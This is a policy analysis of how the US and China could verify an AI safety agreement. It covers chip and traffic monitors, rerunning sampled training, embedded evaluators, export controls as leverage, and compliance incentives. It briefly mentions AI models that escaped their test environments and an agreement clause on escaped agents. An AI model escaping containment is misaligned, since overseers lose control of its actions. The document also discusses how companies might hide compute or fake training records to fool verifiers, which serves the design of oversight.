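Separate devices could avoid that problem. Both sides would examine the design, and each could take some of the devices apart to look for hidden functions. One kind, a network tap, copies a random sample of the data passing between chips. Another measures electric current or heat. Training usually makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while a chip answering users' questions mostly sends out text, so the two jobs produce different readings.

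Researchers have recently tried several places to attach such devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the link between a data centre and the outside world. All traffic has to pass through that link, so a verifier would need far fewer devices than if it fitted one to each chip. The paper cites Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* for a related idea, capping the speed of connections so that chips can do some kinds of work and not others. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the researcher recorded the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip, including periods when training was hidden inside declared work for users. Conditions in that laboratory test were very different from those in a data centre with 100,000 chips and an owner who wants to fool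 the sensors.

If sensors can account for the use of 100,000 chips only to within 5%, as many as 5,000 chips could be doing something else. In three months, at the speed assumed above, those chips could complete about 15 training runs at the draft treaty's limit. A company could also hide more computing by declaring its software less efficient than it is and using the spare chip time for a secret project. Baker and colleagues accept that these devices suit agreements in which a small undeclared share of computing does not matter much.

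The practical work would also be considerable. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment that sits beside the chips, and precise monitoring might need a device for every chip, or millions of devices. A less ambitious agreement could use one sensor per rack of servers, with larger errors. The two countries cannot yet rely on any of these systems, but a meter on outgoing data could be useful sooner because it would show whether a company was respecting the limits that protect its model weights.

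### Rerunning samples of declared work

If a company declares that it trained a model on certain data with certain code, a verifier can test that claim by repeating small pieces of the training. Baker and colleagues trace the method to 2021 work on "proof-of-learning" and to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, who applied it to rules on large training runs.

During training, the company saves the model at regular intervals and records the data it used between saves. It gives the verifier fingerprints of these files as it goes, so that it can't change the records later. The verifier then picks some intervals at random, loads the version saved at the start of each, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved version. The match will be approximate, because chips add numbers in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding.

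If a run has 1,000 intervals and the company has faked 100 of them, a verifier who repeats 30 has about a 96% chance of finding at least one fake, using only 3% of the original computing. If the company faked just 10 intervals, the chance drops to about 26%, so the method is much better at exposing a wholly invented run than a small alteration. A company might also prepare data that makes a false step reproduce correctly, and researchers are still looking for tests that would catch this.

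The same idea would work for pre-release tests, where it may be more useful to the two governments. A verifier with the tested model and the record of a test could feed the record back to the model piece by piece and check that the model would plausibly have taken each recorded step. For the British Zero Energy test, the verifier would not have to repeat all of a 15-hour attack. The verifier could also sample answers that customers had received and check that they came from the tested model, not a later, stronger one.

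These checks require the verifier's computer to hold the company's model weights. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster", perhaps in a guarded room. The verifier would supply and run the machines so that nobody could rig the result. The company's country would control the doors and cables and search people on their way out, and only a short message such as "pass" or "fail" could leave. This is the closest anyone has come to an AI equivalent of the cover that hides a warhead's design from inspectors. The room would have to block radio signals and stop people from carrying out drives, and a single bribed guard might defeat these protections.

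Rerunning also answers only the first two of the four questions, since a verifier can't repeat work that nobody declared. No two governments have yet tried rerunning with a frontier model. The US and China could start with an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and measure how often an honest record fails the check. If honest records failed often, each side would soon accuse the other of violations that were only rounding errors.

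### Which method can check which promise

| Method | Tests run before release | Weights secured | Agents under control | Military decisions left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports and outside tests | Partly: can contradict a reported result | Only after a leak becomes public | Partly: shows how released models behave | Shows written doctrine only |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Yes, if someone talks | Partly | Yes, if someone talks | Partly, and seldom with evidence fit to publish |
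| Outside auditors | Yes, from records and interviews | Yes, on the day of the visit | Yes, from samples of logs and approvals | No, unless armed forces admit them |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, including models used only internally | Yes | Yes, and while it happens | No, unless armed forces admit them |
| Chip counts and inspections | No, but show where untested models could be trained | Partly: guards, locks and isolation | No | No |
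| Monitoring of chips or traffic | Partly: can reveal undeclared training | Partly: measures outgoing data | Partly: shows forbidden connections | No |
| Rerunning declared work | Yes: checks the result and the version tested | No | Partly: checks whether a log is genuine | No |

For this agreement, people inside companies can check more than devices attached to chips can. Much of the technical literature was written with limits on training in mind, which are limits on computing. Power meters cannot show whether a company's staff tested its model, answered an alarm or vetted its contractors. The devices would matter more if the two governments later decided to restrict training, or came to fear secret projects more than careless ones.

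The last column is nearly empty, because armed forces will not let a rival's inspectors watch how they decide to attack. The Straits Times described the September proposals by Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, from Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, as nuclear-style safeguards, but its account mentions no inspectorate, visits to data centres or limits on computing power. A negotiator should not cite the proposals as evidence that Chinese experts accept inspections.

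### A possible text

IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before the two countries need them. A first agreement could use the cheaper methods and test the intrusive ones.

Under the agreement, before a covered model is released, its developer will give both governments a fingerprint of the weights, with the date and result of the official test. Each party will place evaluators, whom the developer does not choose, in every company under its authority that trains covered models. For each model, the evaluators will send both governments a signed statement of what they checked and what they could not see. Each party will protect employees who report a suspected breach to these evaluators. Within a year, each party will let the other's inspectors visit two data centres of the host's choice, count the chips and compare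 the number with the host's declaration.

Developers would give up little under the first point, except that the fingerprint would reveal to a rival government that a new model was coming. Giving only a few days' notice would limit that loss. The United States would need an act of Congress for the second point, because no current law lets the government put evaluators inside an AI company. American companies might also object that telling Beijing what evaluators could not see would show Chinese intelligence where to look. The evaluators could describe those gaps by category, as CNA's account of the METR arrangement does.

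The visits in the fourth point would let both sides practise inspections before the results matter. Inspectors would learn how long a count takes and what the host's guards will tolerate. The visits would prove nothing about compliance, since each host would choose two sites it knew to be compliant. IAEA inspectors have worked with escorts for decades, and the two sides could copy that arrangement. Beijing might refuse even trial visits if it expected the Commerce Department to read the chips' serial numbers, so the first trial could record only the number and type of chips.

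A government could comply with all four points and still run a secret project at an undeclared site. Under the agreement, a company that skipped its tests to save time would be easier to catch than a state that had decided to cheat. If evaluators reported full access everywhere but former employees kept describing projects missing from every statement, the two governments would have reason to move to the more intrusive methods.

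## What each side would give, and why it would keep its word

Inspectors can expose a breach, but a government will still cheat if it expects to gain more than it would lose by being caught. Whether the US and China keep an agreement therefore depends on what each wants from it and what the other could take away. American officials want to stay ahead in AI, and Chinese officials suspect that Americans talk about safety to keep China behind. Washington controls most of the advanced chips that Chinese companies want, and Beijing controls minerals that American industry needs.

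### What Washington fears

Bessent, the leading American official in the AI dialogue, said in June that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". He ranked this risk above safety and job losses, Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). On 14 September, ten days before hosting Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

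McGuire thinks Chinese cyberattacks and military operations using AI may soon be the largest threat to American security, and that Chinese companies will take more of the market as the American lead narrows. For officials who agree, any rule that delays American companies reduces security somewhat. They might accept a month's delay for testing, but a long slowdown would use up much of the lead they are trying to protect.

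### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the lead differ partly because they measure different things. The research group Epoch AI compares release dates of American and Chinese models and finds that the Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk cites that figure in its article on a slowdown but would add about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. McGuire put the gap at eight months in May. Trump's figure of a year or more is the highest.

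Chinese state media prefer a different figure. Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's figure, because two students a year apart in school might score 97% and 94% on the same exam if both found it easy.

It is unclear how large a lead would make Washington comfortable with slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that none of the people he or she asked in Washington had a clear figure, though several wanted tighter chip controls first so that the country could slow down later. Qian thinks Americans worry about Chinese advantages, such as an electricity supply about twice the size of America's, that matter little at the frontier while Chinese companies lack chips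 and memory. If so, Washington might be no readier to sign with a 12-month lead than with a seven-month one. American negotiators could guard against this by deciding privately, before the talks, how much of the lead they would risk and in exchange for what.

### What Beijing fears

On the day of Trump's post, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American debate about AI disasters "fear-mongering" that would get in the way of sound global rules. Global Times went further, arguing that Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to are both trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the newspaper that companies finding it harder to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down, but that none of these companies would really slow down themselves.

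Beijing already treats AI safety and American chip controls as one subject. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to hold back Chinese technology, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). In July Xi called for human control of AI and objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Guo made almost the same complaint about American chip controls in November.

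The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei also asked democracies in his September essay to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". But someone who wants to stay ahead of China can still be right about the dangers, and Chinese researchers take them seriously too. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI figures showing that Chinese scientists' monthly output of frontier AI safety papers rose about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Yet only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with any release over the past year. Beijing could require the other five to publish theirs too without conceding anything to Washington.

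American diplomacy just before the Shenzhen summit probably deepened the suspicion. On 15 November the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, which commits the US and nine partners to protect AI supply chains. VOA lists the partners as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, to protect ports, power and computer networks, and to act jointly against "economic coercion". All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that, according to the State Department, does not aim to isolate any country.

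Asked about the declaration the next day, Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups and divisions along ideological lines. She did not threaten the summit, and said the two governments were still in touch about it. The declaration contains no safety rules, so it doesn't compete directly with an agreement on testing or incidents. But it gives Beijing a reason to ask whether any standard the ten countries later adopt would be open to China.

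### Chips as the main thing to trade

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it loosened the rules last winter. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. In January, the Commerce Department began judging such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The US tightened the rules again in November.

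The strict terms included independent testing in the US before export, a cap on Chinese sales at half of American ones, and a 25% tariff (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. But their government reportedly indicated it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances, partly because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. By late November Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

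Americans disagree about whether such sales help the United States. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei, its main Chinese rival, a protected market to improve in. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the best argument against the hawks. Others argue that China will build its own chips whatever Nvidia sells. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the idea of keeping China "hooked" on American technology ignores Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Beijing's reluctance over the H200 supports this view, and also suggests that China would promise little on safety in return for slightly outdated chips.

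Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre outside the US will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts the limit at roughly 200 of the best Blackwell chips. Advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, because officials think smugglers use those countries. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration against smuggling only a day before the rule was issued.

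Existing arrangements will need a licence within 90 days, and the public can comment until 19 January, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). McGuire told ChinaTalk that the rule was real progress but left "one huge loophole", because Chinese companies could still rent chips inside the US. He expects them to switch from renting in Malaysia to renting in northern Virginia unless the Commerce Department closes the loophole.

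Beijing called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). An obvious countermeasure was to resume China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, because the suspension of that ban was due to expire that month.

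The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. Bessent's department was therefore tightening the chip controls the same week he went to Shenzhen to discuss AI safety. He can offer Beijing a deal covering both chips and AI safety more easily than a diplomat could, but Chinese officials will find it hard to believe him if he says the two issues are separate.

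### What the chips are worth

The think tank IFP has published an estimate that allows a rough calculation of how much the controls matter. It finds that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation then gives the Chinese companies back about half of that. Sixteen is two doubled three times, or four doublings from one, so each doubling of the ratio is worth about 3.25 months. If *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, the lead from computing alone is about

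3.25 × log₂ *R* months.

Chips rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026, according to an IFP estimate in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk puts the share at two-fifths. McGuire expects China to make only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American companies have. If Chinese companies had nothing else, American companies would have about 50 times as much.

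| What China loses | Ratio | Lead from computing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 13 months |
| A quarter of its computing power | 21 | 14.3 months |
| Two-fifths | 27 | 15.4 months |
| Everything except chips it makes itself | 50 | 18.3 months |

The last row agrees with the lower end of McGuire's forecast that much tighter controls could stretch the lead to 18 or 24 months. But it assumes that distillation and smuggling stop and that Chinese factories don't catch up. The November rule alone would add only one to two and a half months, even if nobody found a way around it. If Washington gave up the rule in a bargain, its loss and Beijing's gain would both be modest.

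### Salib's proposal

Peter Salib, a law professor, thinks Washington should use such controls to get an agreement on the pace of AI development. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from calls by American AI companies to slow down after several models escaped their test environments. They argue that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so a deal has to be mutual, and an American plan to slow both countries while preserving the American lead will fail. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring Beijing to such a deal. The obvious way to throttle China is to cut it off from chips, chip-making machines and rented computing.

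To get from the premise to the threat, the argument needs one more step. A country that is behind may prefer to keep racing even when the other side offers fair terms. The threat has to make racing worse than signing. Suppose Beijing values the possible outcomes like this, with invented numbers:

| Outcome | Value to Beijing |
|---|---|
| China keeps racing and Washington does not throttle it | 6 |
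| Both slow down and China can still draw level | 5 |
| China keeps racing while Washington throttles it | 3 |
| Both slow down and China stays second for good | 2 |

Without a threat, Beijing keeps racing. If it is certain that Washington would throttle it, it prefers the mutual deal to racing, but it still turns down permanent second place. If it puts the chance of throttling at *t*, racing is worth 6 − 3*t*, which is less than the mutual deal's 5 only when *t* is more than a third. A president known for easing controls after a friendly summit may not convince Beijing that the chance is even that high.

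For a threat to work, Washington must also promise to hold back if Beijing agrees. The November rule came into force with no safety condition attached, so China would face the restriction whether it signed or not. Congress may soon make such a promise harder to keep. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had cleared three chip bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block licences for advanced chips. The version a House committee approved in January would also require officials to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than the H200. If these bills pass, Trump will be able to threaten tighter chip restrictions but will have much less freedom to call them off.

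Salib's title includes the phrase *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, which suggests that restrictions could be traded. McGuire wants to keep them. He sees three ways to change Beijing's mind: let China catch up and hope that it behaves well, tighten export controls, or wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis. He would tighten the controls and keep them out of the dialogue.

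McGuire expects a China that has fallen far behind to negotiate for limits on American AI, while Salib's premise implies that it would refuse any terms that made the gap permanent. Cold War history gives both views some support. The Soviet Union signed the test ban in 1963, when it had far fewer nuclear weapons than the US, but it accepted limits on its missiles only in 1972, after it had roughly caught up. The test ban did not stop it from catching up, which may be why the Soviet Union could sign it.

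More recent evidence is a problem for both. When Trump started a trade war in 2025, China retaliated so effectively that he backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. Beijing could answer throttling with a minerals embargo, and American companies would then press Trump to settle.

### Keeping safety out of the bargaining

Thorbecke argues that neither tariff truces nor access to chips should be exchanged for promises about dangers that cross borders, and that the talks should aim to show each side what the other fears and what it is doing about it. Keeping chips out of the exchange also makes practical sense. If Washington traded chips for a safety measure, Beijing would have a reason to withhold the next measure until Washington offered more, and the first measure would end whenever the supply of chips did.

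Safety talks can apparently survive a quarrel over chips if neither side makes one a condition of the other. China's commerce ministry said that the November rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and critics can cite this as evidence that the two subjects are already linked. But the meeting in Shenzhen still took place three days after the rule, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI.

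The concessions each side makes will probably depend on the clause. A warning about escaped agents helps both countries, so neither should have to make a concession to get it. A rule that delays Chinese open-weight models would make Chinese companies lose customers, so Beijing will want something in return. If Washington trades computing power for such a rule, renting out chips is better than selling them, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer within a day, while a sold chip stays in China. Because the November rule requires a licence instead of imposing a ban, the Commerce Department could offer licences to Chinese companies whose models had gone through the agreed tests.

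American hawks would object that the offer helps a rival train better models. Beijing might see it as a way for American officials to supervise Chinese laboratories, and could ask for a matching promise on minerals. The offer would fail if companies passed the tests and still did not get their licences.

### When keeping a promise pays

Let *G* be what a government gains by cheating, *p* the chance that the other side catches it, and *C* what it then loses. It does better to comply when

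*G* < *p* × *C*, or *C* > *G* / *p*.

In the example where chip inspectors visit 20 of 100 sites and five of the 100 break the rules, the chance of catching the cheater, *p*, is 68%. To deter cheating, the loss from being caught must then be more than about 1.5 times the gain. If the inspectors overlook half of the breaches at the sites they visit, *p* falls to 41% and the loss must be about 2.4 times the gain. If *p* is 10%, the loss must be ten times the gain. The formula assumes that the cheater keeps its gain even if caught, as a company would after training a better model.

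The gain from cheating and the penalty for it can both be measured in months of progress. Suppose a Chinese company skips a 30-day test and releases its model a month early, and that the chance of detection is again 68%. The penalty must then set China back by at least a month and a half. By the estimates above, cutting off rented computing would set China back about 1.3 months if it makes up a quarter of China's total and 2.4 months if it makes up two-fifths, so this penalty might be enough. But Washington can't use it if it has already cut off the computing. A secret project that gained six months would require a penalty of almost nine months, and even restricting China to its own chips would set it back only about five. Chip controls can therefore help enforce a rule on testing much better than a rule on the pace of development.

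A penalty also deters only if the other side expects to suffer it. If there is an even chance that Washington would forgive a breach to protect a trade deal, the penalty has to double, to about three times the gain. ChinaTalk's discussion of the November rule includes a complaint of "zero consequences" for the diversion of three million chips. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, noted there that Trump seemed largely unaware of the rule on the day it came out. Beijing could reasonably conclude from this that American penalties are negotiable.

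The size of the US lead affects both governments' incentives to keep the agreement. A country that believes it is about to catch up gains more from an extra month than one that is hopelessly behind. On this point, McGuire's case for a wide gap is sound. But a wide gap also makes it harder for China to punish the US, and if only one side can enforce an agreement, the stronger side has little reason to keep it. China's best means of punishing an American breach is its control of minerals, and American companies would have to believe that threat too.

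Secrecy makes cheating harder to detect. It also makes an honest government look suspicious, and fear of the other side's cheating can be enough to break an agreement. Let *q* be the chance that the other side is already cheating, and *L* the extra ground a government would lose by having kept its own promise. It now complies only if

*G* + *q* × *L* < *p* × *C*.

Suppose skipping the test gains one month, being the only honest party loses three, and the chance that the other side cheats, *q*, is one in three. The left side then rises from one month to two, and the penalty must be almost three months instead of one and a half, even if nobody has cheated. Sheehan, quoted by Thorbecke, expects leaders who can't see what the other country is doing to "assume the worst". The two governments could easily arrange signed statements and exchanges of test results to reduce *q*, which may be more useful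 than increasing the penalty.

### Answering a breach

Most breaches will probably be small, such as a company releasing an updated model without retesting it or an official sending a report a week late. If the only response is to leave the agreement, the other government will usually do nothing, and small breaches will become normal. The agreement needs milder responses: asking a question, sending evaluators to visit, and suspending the matching obligation or licence. The response should depend on whether the company's government ordered the breach or punished the company when it found out.

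Countries would need to respond to a breach faster than they did under missile treaties. The US accused Russia in 2014 of violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but did not withdraw until 2019. An AI company could release several generations of models in that time. Treaties usually require six months' notice of withdrawal, which is nearly as long as the entire US lead over China by Epoch AI's estimate. A country that found a breach after three months and then had to keep its own promises for another six could lose more than it was trying to protect. The agreement should let it suspend the breached clause within weeks, while full withdrawal takes longer.

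Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-party treaty seriously breaches it, the other may suspend or end it. China has joined the convention, and the US accepts much of it as customary international law. No such rule applies to a political declaration, so its drafters would have to include one.

### What a scandal or a new president could undo

The November rule shows how quickly events outside the talks can change what Washington offers. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was working for China and had a close relationship with Huang. Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged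 an affair, resigned on 12 November and got his job back 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. The Commerce Department issued its rule four days after the resignation. Huang has said he never believed the former executive was a spy, and on 1 December he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

None of this concerned whether China was keeping its word on AI safety. But if chip licences had been China's reward for testing its models, the scandal might have ended the licences, and Beijing could then have stopped the testing.

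Beijing has tried to protect itself by relying on Trump personally. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that "Trump is Xi's best option" because he is friendlier than much of his own administration. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Democrats, who have called for stricter chip controls, take over both houses of Congress in January, and Trump leaves office two years later. In 2018 he withdrew the US from the Iran nuclear agreement, to which China was also a party, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Chinese officials have to expect that Trump's successor could withdraw from an agreement he makes with them.

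Xi faces no election, but a Chinese promise is not permanent either. Beijing suspended nuclear consultations over arms sales to Taiwan, a dispute that was not about the consultations themselves. An exit clause should make it harder for either government to let one quarrel spread to everything else:

> A party that suspects a breach will first ask about it, and the other party will answer within 10 days. If the answer does not settle the matter, the first party may suspend the same obligation, and any licence or other benefit tied to it, on 14 days' notice. Either party may leave the agreement on six months' notice, with written reasons. The incident channel will stay open for two years after that. A dispute over tariffs, export controls, minerals or arms sales is not a reason to suspend the incident channel.

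American officials might dislike the second point because a Chinese accusation, true or not, could release Beijing from its obligations in just over three weeks. Requiring the accuser to name the model, the date and the promise allegedly broken would make false claims easier to expose. Beijing may object that the fourth point leaves Washington free to tighten chip controls while China keeps responding on the channel. It would lose little by agreeing, because Chinese power companies would need American warnings just as much during a trade war. Neither side could make the other obey the clause in a bad crisis. If either government ignored messages after each new tariff or export rule, the channel would not be separate from trade disputes in practice.
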